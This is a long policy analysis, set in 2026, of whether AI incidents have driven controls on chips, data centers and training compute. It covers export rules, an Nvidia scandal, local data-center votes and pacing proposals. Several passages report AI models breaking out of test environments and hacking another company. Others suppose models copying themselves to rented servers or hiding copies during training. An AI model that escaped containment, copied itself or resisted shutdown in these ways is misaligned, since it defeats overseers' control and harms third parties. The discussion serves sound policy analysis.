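AI incidents were one of several reasons SAFE's sponsors gave for the bill. When they published an outline in November, Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited both "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Parts of the draft also seem to respond to the break-in. SAFE would make developers liable to third parties, such as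 Hugging Face in that incident. It would also have evaluators test models before internal use, and the break-in happened during an internal test at OpenAI.

The incidents did not visibly win Republican votes in Congress. In July the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party. By December Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised version, and SAFE had one Republican sponsor. The fifteen Republican attorneys general who signed a letter to one company show that concern crossed party lines, but signing it committed them to much less than supporting a new federal regulator would.

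Public opinion and the November elections may explain as much as the incidents do. A poll for Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, and Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms. Either could have encouraged legislators to write stronger bills and drop the override of state laws. The break-ins may also have influenced voters, which makes the causes hard to separate. The friction model fits this history fairly well, because pressure built up from the Chinese campaign, the Mythos announcement, the break-ins and the election, but Congress had still not passed a law by December.

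The parts of the new proposals that affect computing power are the least connected to the incidents. No model was improving itself at Hugging Face. Becker justified the California bill by citing the speed of the race between developers and the fears AI companies had expressed privately, and the companies themselves had begun debating "pacing". The break-ins made it easier for supporters of compute limits to argue that developers can't be trusted to control their models. But supporters needed a separate reason to restrict computing power, and they took it from forecasts of what AI might soon do.

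## What has driven the controls on chips and data centers that already exist?

Rivalry with China has driven American controls on AI chips since 2022, while worries about electricity bills and water have driven most local limits on data centers. No AI accident prompted either. However, a scandal at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sped up one export rule in November 2026 and may help others pass Congress. Laws with thresholds in FLOP were motivated more by fear of AI itself, but they don't limit how much computing power anyone uses.

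### Keeping advanced chips from China

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule identified these chips by how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Training a large model depends on both, because thousands of chips work on it together. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment. BIS said China was using advanced chips for weapons, military planning, and human rights abuses.

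No accident or attack preceded the October 2022 US rule restricting chip exports to China. A national commission had urged tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, and officials had worried for years about Chinese companies passing civilian technology to the military. ChatGPT can't have been the trigger, since OpenAI released it almost eight weeks after the rule.

A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia designed versions for China that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test. It now relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP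 of about 15,800, compared with the limit of 4,800.

In late August 2023, shortly before that year's rule, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many American officials had expected, and members of Congress demanded a tougher policy. But newspapers had already reported in June that the administration was planning new limits on AI chips. The phone probably made the rule easier to defend, but I can find little in the rule's design that responds to it.

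### A worldwide cap that never applied

The diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to a cap on computing power than any other American measure. The Biden administration sorted countries into three groups. About 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, and China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. The rest, well over a hundred countries, each got an allowance of about 790 million TPP through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The allowance equaled roughly 50,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what any of the five leading American companies was using by the end of 2025.

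The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy. It also added a control on exporting the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. The White House warned that powerful AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Fear of AI therefore contributed to the rule, but the administration was mainly worried about hostile users and cited no accident.

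American companies faced some limits too. To get the broadest approval for building abroad, a company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. The rule did not limit how much it could build at home.

Most of the rule never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to comply, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Chip companies had objected, and so had friendly governments that didn't want an American limit on their data centers. Since a limit on foreign customers did not survive this opposition, a limit on American developers would probably face even stronger opposition.

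Export policy then loosened further. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The following month, BIS adopted the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials consider such sales case by case. The administration wanted better trade relations with China and more sales for American companies, and nothing had happened to make the chips seem safer.

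### Renting what one cannot buy

Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to import, for example by using a cluster in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided over a network.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes how it works:

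1. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count as well.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
3. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after it has bought the chips.
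4. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At a third of their rated speed, these would need more than a year for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and over a decade for one of 10²⁶. This makes the limit severe for a Chinese developer that depends on rented chips. Such a developer could still spread its work over unconnected data centers, but large training runs are hard to divide that way.

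The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies will have to identify their users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Few of these requirements affect a developer that trains its models in the United States.

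### Did the Nvidia scandal cause the new rule?

Four days before the government released the rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. NPR said it had not verified the claims about her. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Nvidia says it has complied with export controls. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang eleven days after he resigned.

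Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. NPR adds that the administration had resisted further rules of this kind. But officials took more than four days to write such a technical rule. By late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported that a rule was under way. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

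The scandal probably sped up the rule and affected who controlled it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) then stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Information noted that a finished rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

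The rule also did little about the most serious allegation, that chips were being smuggled into China. Smuggling was already illegal, and the rule mainly restricts renting chips outside China, which had been legal. Officials used the measure they had ready, as happened with the larger no-fly zone after Gatwick.

The affair meets only some of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and rare for the public, and it suggested that more chips might be reaching China than Congress knew. But it does not meet the condition that the public and officials learn of the event at the same time. The Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a government statement quoted by ABC News, and intelligence officials reportedly briefed Trump about Huang's relationship in October 2025. Officials dealt with the matter quietly for a year. The rule came within three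 weeks of a New York Times report on the briefing, so publicity seems to have mattered more than what officials already knew.

### The hearings and the defense bill

Congress questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang twice in the first week of December 2026. House members questioned him in private for more than eleven hours, and by the committees' count he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026). On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The committee also authorized a subpoena for Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

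The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others of that class, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
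- The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including ASML's, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

All three bills predate the scandal. In July, the South China Morning Post reported on the move to put them in the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The scandal could therefore have changed only the bills' contents or prospects.

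There is decent evidence that the scandal won support for the proposal. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got Congress to drop a similar measure from the defense bill. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it, and complained that Huang now claimed to support it. Nvidia also announced that week that many of its overseas cloud customers would have to use software that can track chips. A company under investigation for letting chips slip away can hardly campaign against tracking them. In the friction model's terms, the scandal weakened the main opponent of a proposal that already had plenty of pressure behind it.

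The scandal may have had less effect on the text of the legislation. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the rules on servicing machines even as the scandal unfolded. The defense bill also improves the measures' chances for reasons unrelated to Nvidia. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump would find the bill hard to veto because he wants the military spending in it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

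So a scandal that injured nobody is probably acting as a focusing event for hardware controls. That gives the prediction some support, but the scandal was not an AI incident, because no model malfunctioned. The public learned that chips might be reaching the wrong buyers, and restricting sales is the natural response. None of the three bills would restrict an American company's training runs at home, and the bills' supporters want American developers to stay ahead.

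### Thresholds that start paperwork

Legislators have also included computing power in laws about AI models. These laws address what AI might do, so one would expect incidents to have influenced them.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
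| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety plans, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

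The two state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The EU and the United States based their compute thresholds on the models of 2023. The EU's threshold was low enough to cover GPT-4 and perhaps one or two rivals. The American order set its threshold several times above the compute used to train any known model, so that it would apply to the next generation. No one had found that models become dangerous at either threshold. California and New York later adopted the American threshold, which developers already knew.

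Both thresholds have become dated. The leading developers now often far exceed the EU threshold, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American one. Legislators could change the thresholds, but that would change only who has to file reports and run tests. To turn a threshold into a cap, they would have to ban anyone from crossing it, or require permission to do so.

Developers can estimate the size of a training run in advance, which makes it a convenient way to pick out models for scrutiny, but it is only a rough guide to danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, one of his complaints was that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. SB 53, now California's main law on the dangers of frontier AI, dropped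 this requirement and includes a plan for a public computing cluster, which aims to give more people access to computing power.

### Was ChatGPT the trigger?

No incident led to these laws, but the release of ChatGPT is a plausible trigger for the first two. Within months, people who had never thought about AI were using it. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The American order followed in October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

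The European case is less simple. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without special rules for general-purpose models. National governments then worked on adding some, and agreed on their version six days after ChatGPT came out, too soon for ChatGPT to have made much difference. The European Parliament went further in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on such models, partly to protect European developers. The compromise reached that December included the computing threshold because it let negotiators put the strictest duties on only a few very large models.

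ChatGPT helped put large models on the agenda and increased the pressure for a rule, but negotiators decided what it said. ChatGPT's launch, like that of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, alarmed officials although nothing had gone wrong, and they responded with testing and reporting.

### Why voters turned against data centers

The most popular hardware controls in the United States are local. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

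Opponents mostly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B, a news organization that covered the votes. In the grid region that includes Virginia, home to the world's largest concentration of data centers, the price utilities pay to reserve generating capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day in one yearly auction to $270 in the next. Data centers were a major reason for the increase, and households pay part of that cost even if they never use AI.

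Concerns about water are strongest in dry places. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data center after protests over its water supply. The refusal led the developer to switch to a design that cools mostly with air, but the project continued on the same site, which lay outside the city. Elsewhere, people living near data centers have complained about the constant hum of cooling fans.

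Jobs are a more complicated motive. Some voters fear that AI will take their jobs, and they might welcome a national limit on AI. Others object that a finished data center employs few people, and a better offer to the town could change their minds. Construction unions often support the projects because building them takes years of work.

Fear of an AI catastrophe is hard to find in local campaigns, and a local ban would be an odd response to it, because a model trained in Texas is just as dangerous to a Michigan town that has refused a data center. The timing also makes the break-in at Hugging Face an unlikely cause. Local measures usually have to qualify for a November ballot by August, so most campaigns were probably under way before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21.

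New York has gone further than individual towns by banning data center construction for one year, but developers can still build in other states. A national moratorium would prevent this. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for one, and more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress to impose one. The groups mainly cited energy, water and the climate. Sanders emphasized jobs and the power of a few very rich people, and has also warned that humans could lose control of AI.

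Suppose the country's AI computing power would otherwise double in a year, and a one-year national ban on new data centers still let companies add 30% by putting better chips in existing buildings. They would end the year with 1.3 times their starting computing power instead of double, which is 35% less than they would have had without the ban. That would be a sweeping control, because every leading developer would have to shrink its plans. Congress has not come close to passing such a ban.

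Other countries have imposed national limits for similarly local reasons. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their electricity use. In 2022 the Dutch government banned very large ones in most of the country for nine months, after a dispute over a site Meta had chosen. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new ones around Dublin. All three limits began before ChatGPT was released, and none was prompted by an accident. They show that a rich, business-friendly government will sometimes halt construction when grid capacity or land runs short.

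### Looking for exceptions

I know of no binding hardware rule that was made in response to an AI incident, though some cases come fairly close. If incidents had influenced hardware policy more than rivalry or local costs had, there should be at least one such rule.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that nearly matched the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. In April the Trump administration began requiring licenses for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the earlier rules, but it reversed itself in July. The DeepSeek release harmed nobody. It alarmed officials because a Chinese company had caught up, so this case fits the pattern of rivalry.

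The American order of 2023 is a better exception because it concerned hardware and came largely from worries about AI itself. It required companies to report large training runs and any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. But it didn't limit these clusters, and it followed a product launch and expert warnings. California's new bill on computing power for self-improving AI has similar origins. It would impose a limit, but it is only a proposal.

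The comparison is somewhat skewed against incidents, because chip controls have had more than four years to develop, while the first widely noticed break-ins by AI models were less than five months old in early December 2026. Few earlier AI incidents gave anyone a reason to restrict hardware. The limited influence of incidents so far could therefore mean that their effect is small, or that it needs more time or a worse incident to appear.

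Export controls may also make domestic limits easier to write. The November rule already defines how to add up the computing power that a group of customers uses, when to treat several data centers as one, and what a supplier has to know about its buyers. A law requiring American developers to get a license above a much higher total could reuse most of those definitions. Congress would still have to supply the legal authority and decide to hold back American companies, which chip policy has so far tried to keep ahead.

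## Which kinds of AI incident would move policy toward hardware?

Even an alarming incident leads to limits on computing power only if people see it as a warning about AI itself and think restricting chips would help. Few incidents meet both conditions. Those that make chip restrictions look like the answer mostly involve foreign buyers, so they give Congress little reason to restrict American developers.

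### What makes an incident a warning?

AI safety researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier development have proposed eight criteria for judging whether an event could help bring one about:

1. Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
2. Timely: it comes early enough for governments to act.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: its effects arrive within a short time, so people don't gradually get used to them.
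5. Unexpected: it goes well beyond what people had thought possible.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe AI caused it, whether or not it did.
7. Followed by backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
8. Met by a ready response: somebody already has a well-formed policy to offer.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event already includes suddenness and rarity. The researchers add attribution and backlash, but most of their own examples fit at least one of those two criteria poorly.

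A pandemic that somebody engineered with AI would be sudden and frightening, but the public might never learn of AI's part in it. Scientists still don't know where the 1918 influenza began. An AI company could search for the attacker's conversations only if it had kept them, and a careful attacker would spread the work across several accounts and models. Even proof might not turn people against AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, describes a scenario in which AI companies respond to such an attack by asking for permission to rush ahead with a better AI for pandemic defense.

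Military uses of AI are even less likely to serve as warnings. Armies adopt AI gradually and mostly in secret, and they like the results. If AI-written software let one drone beat ten others, defense ministries would be impressed and probably buy more of it. Footage of armed robots controlling a crowd in a rich democracy would shock people, but they might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer rather than the companies that train frontier models.

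Cyberattacks on essential services are easier to attribute to AI, because an AI company can often see in its logs that its model was used. The impression they make depends on how much they disrupt daily life. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel distributor. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers lined up for gasoline across the Southeast. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. However, the likely response to either kind of attack is to buy better defenses, including AI ones.

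The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. By that they mean a response good enough to prevent catastrophe, but the prediction about sweeping controls could come true without one. Most of their examples are also much too harmful to count as minor.

A minor version of the pandemic case would be a plot that the police stop in time, like the airliner plot of 2006. It might work better as a warning than a successful attack. The police would have a suspect, a laboratory and perhaps a record of the suspect's conversations with a chatbot, so attribution would be much easier. But the natural remedies would be stronger safeguards on models and stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA, neither of which restricts chips.

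### Officials and researchers fear different things

Suppose a company catches one of its models copying itself to another server. An AI safety researcher would be alarmed, because a model that can copy itself may be very hard to shut down. A national security official might conclude only that something odd happened and the company fixed it. Some people who work on AI policy therefore expect officials to react more strongly to an AI system that designs a new weapon of mass destruction, finds software flaws that impress the intelligence agencies, or suddenly strengthens a country's military.

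This is informed speculation, but it fits what happened in 2026, when the White House reacted more to a model's hacking ability than to its escape from a test. The remedy people favor also depends on which danger they fear. Officials who worry about enemies with powerful AI will want to keep chips and models away from them while American developers move faster, whereas researchers who worry about losing control of AI will want American developers to slow down too. The incidents most likely to get security officials to act are therefore the least likely to lead to limits on American developers.

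Researchers could try to make their concerns easier for officials to understand. One proposal is to let a model that tries to escape by copying itself continue in a fake environment, and record what it does next. An official who ignored the copying might pay attention if the model then tried to make a biological weapon. Another proposal is to persuade intelligence agencies to list warning signs in advance. If they listed three, a report that two had appeared would be hard to dismiss as an isolated fault.

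Skeptics reply that near misses are unconvincing because nothing terrible has happened yet. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny. On this view, whether an event is a warning shot depends on what people already believe about AI. This is a good argument against waiting for an incident to change minds. But a harmless incident could still have a large effect on people who are already worried, and there were many more of them in 2026 than in 2023.

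### When would restricting chips make sense?

Most AI incidents have less drastic remedies than restricting chips. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to real incidents, including internal investigations, changes to a product's features, and legal mandates. After Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data, the company cancelled the access token and investigated. After criticism of how ChatGPT treated users in distress, OpenAI changed its answers to personal questions and added reminders to take breaks.

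Hardware becomes a more natural remedy under three conditions.

An incident could move policy toward hardware if nobody can recall the model involved. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a company that never released its model might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy, because training involves many copies on different machines. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore argues that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a limit on large clusters could prevent a more capable successor but would not stop a model already in circulation.

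Another condition is that people believe the model did something dangerous because its training run used so much compute, and that a larger run would produce something worse.

The last is that restricting access to chips is the only way to constrain a foreign actor. A government can fine a company at home or order it to turn a model off. It can't do either to a hacking group abroad, but it may be able to stop that group from buying chips.

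A government has a direct reason to restrict all its own developers only if it believes that large training runs are dangerous in themselves. A model that cannot be recalled may justify rules on what developers release. Dependence on foreign chip buyers justifies export controls, and a country that fears foreign AI may be even less willing to slow its own.

### Six hypothetical incidents

Suppose that each of the following incidents kills nobody and does limited damage. The judgments in the table are rough.

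| Incident | Is the model beyond recall? | Would people blame the amount of compute? | Are chips the only lever abroad? | Likeliest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into another company during tests | No | Probably not | No | Audits of testing, and power to shut models down |
| A criminal misuses an openly released model | Yes | Probably not | If the developer is foreign | Limits on releasing models |
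| An AI system runs itself on rented chips | Perhaps | Probably not | Sometimes | Identity checks by cloud providers |
| A foreign group attacks, using smuggled chips | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes | Chip tracking and stricter export rules |
| A data center gets the blame for a power failure | No model involved | They would blame electricity use | No | Grid rules and local building limits |
| A lab loses control of a model during training | Uncertain | Quite possibly | No | An order to stop the run, then perhaps licenses for large runs |

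After **a break-in during a company's tests**, the company still has the model and can turn it off, so the obvious remedies apply to testing and to the model. That was the response in 2026, when US legislators from both parties proposed letting the government shut down dangerous systems, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes. Repetition is the best reason to expect a stronger response next time. If companies kept improving their test environments and each larger model still got out, blaming the environment would become harder, and people might conclude that companies cannot safely contain models above a certain size.

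**Misuse of an openly released model.** If a teenager used a downloaded model to shut off a town's water pumps for an afternoon, legislators would probably try to restrict the release of the next such model. But if a foreign company had released the model, a domestic release rule would not reach that company, and export controls on chips would look more attractive. Those controls could slow the company's next model but would do nothing about the one the teenager used. They may also become less useful over time. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects today's frontier risks to come eventually from open models on consumer hardware, which no government could restrict without regulating ordinary computers.

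**An AI system running itself on rented chips.** A model copies itself to a cloud service and pays for it by doing freelance work online. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that cloud companies can cut off a self-spreading AI system's access to hardware. The natural next step would be a law requiring these companies to check who their customers are, and ordinary developers would pass the check. There might be no law if the cloud company closed the account within a day and the problem looked fixed. The problem would be much harder to fix if the copies had already moved to hijacked computers in many countries. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet, or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, against a dangerous system of this kind.

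**An attack by a foreign group using smuggled chips** would probably help pass the bills on chip tracking and exports already before Congress. However, the group might have needed very few chips. If it ran a downloaded model on a single small cluster, even strict export controls might not have stopped the attack, and opponents of the bills would point this out. Legislators might still pass them, because the bills were already written and would let American companies go on training as before.

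**A power failure that people blame on a data center.** If a large data center suddenly disconnected from the grid and caused a regional blackout, the remedy would have to involve hardware. None of the three conditions really applies here, because they leave out the simplest reason to restrict data centers, which is their effect on the neighbors. Regulators would probably set rules for how large sites connect to the grid, and more towns would refuse to host them. The main reason to doubt that building would be limited is that a developer could offer to pay for batteries or its own power plant. But the incident would hit American companies directly and add to an opposition that already wins local votes, so it might lead to limits on more hardware at home than a break-in by an AI model would, even if the model in the data center had worked perfectly.

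**A lab's loss of control during training.** A model might interfere with its own training and hide copies of itself on the company's servers until staff cut the power. This would be the strongest case for a sweeping control, because the danger appears during a large training run, before anyone has released or misused the model. A government might stop the run and then require licenses for others of that size. But the company would know first and could call the incident a software fault. The government would also have to show that the size of the run was the problem. If a smaller model later did the same thing, a limit on large runs would look like the wrong answer, and legislators might restrict automated AI research instead.

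### Proposals that are ready for use

People have drafted caps on training compute since at least 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the text of a treaty that would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of compute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a much more detailed version. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the proposed limit, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. The agreement would therefore affect every leading developer at once, unlike the higher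 thresholds in existing laws.

To enforce the limits, governments would move AI chips into monitored data centers. Outside these centers, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a third of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about six years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore secretly train a model that required approval, but could not come close to a banned run in any useful time. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, power use and informants, and inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the monitored sites.

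Better algorithms would weaken the limits every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a developer who obeyed the limit could, in less than three years, match a model that would take 20 times the limit to train today. Barnett, who co-wrote the agreement, gives estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten this to about nine months. The agreement therefore also restricts research that makes AI more capable, and has officials interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. These measures would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and opponents would probably attack them first.

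The chips that companies already own are another difficulty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that controls need to cover only new chips, because the unregulated share of the world's hardware would then shrink. Scher and colleagues disagree, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips can train the same model whether it makes up 10% or 1% of the world's stock. They are right if the aim is to prevent even one dangerous training run. If the aim is only to slow the leading companies, controls on new chips may be enough, since those companies need new chips to stay ahead.

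Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe ways to build a "Compute Pause Button" into the hardware. Their proposals differ in how soon they could be ready:

- Licenses on chips: each chip gets a budget of operations and stops or slows down once it has used them up, until the owner obtains a new license. A regulator could pause development by refusing to renew. The paper estimates that a version based on software updates to existing chips could be ready within a year, but people might forge licenses or tamper with the software.
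- Limits on networking: chips can exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group. This could also take less than a year. But Google DeepMind researchers have already trained models across distant chips with about a hundredth of the usual data exchange, so the limit may soon matter much less.
- Tamper-proof counters: a sealed processor records how much computation has gone into a model and stops the run at the cap. This needs several years of research. Developers might also get around it by splitting one run of 10²⁵ FLOP into ten that each looked like 10²⁴.

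The license is the most useful of these after an incident because officials could apply it to chips already in use, but it is also the least secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policy proposals often assume such controls will work without demonstrating it. A legislature acting in a hurry could easily make this mistake, as the Clipper chip's designers did with much more time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a cruder option, a worldwide halt to AI chip production. This would need no new technology, but it would also stop ordinary growth in AI services.

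### Could one country act alone?

Proposals for the United States alone are newer and easier to adopt. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with several domestic options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. A milder version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They think the government could require pacing immediately, with very little preparation.

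Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a similar idea in November. Companies would log what every chip was doing, and independent auditors would check the totals. The government could then cap the share of compute used to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for that purpose, and a cap of 15% would cut this by about three-quarters. But if the company doubled its total compute every year, it would be using as much for that purpose as before the cap after about two years. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year.

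A cap of this kind would be a sweeping compute control if it bound all the leading developers, though nobody would have to give up any chips. Companies could keep earning money from their hardware, which makes the cap easier to accept than a ban on new data centers. Auditing it would be harder than counting chips, because some research makes models both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely.

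Both kinds of proposal face strong political resistance. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and suggest starting with information sharing. They estimate that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), called for slower growth in AI capabilities. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown within days because, he said, America had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao adds that even Amodei conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a limit they could verify.

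Public opinion is more favorable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. But people who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily favor a particular remedy, and many respondents may care more about jobs or electricity prices than about training runs.

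Even AI companies that favor slowing down disagree with campaigners about how far to go. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them under five headings, none of which mentions chips: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. Amodei also called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) disagrees and calls for a pause as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If an incident soon made legislators willing to act, they would have several proposals to choose from, and the companies would probably support the ones that didn't limit their total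 compute.

### The case against extraordinary measures

Some opponents think that such measures would be a mistake even after a serious incident. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe three features of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

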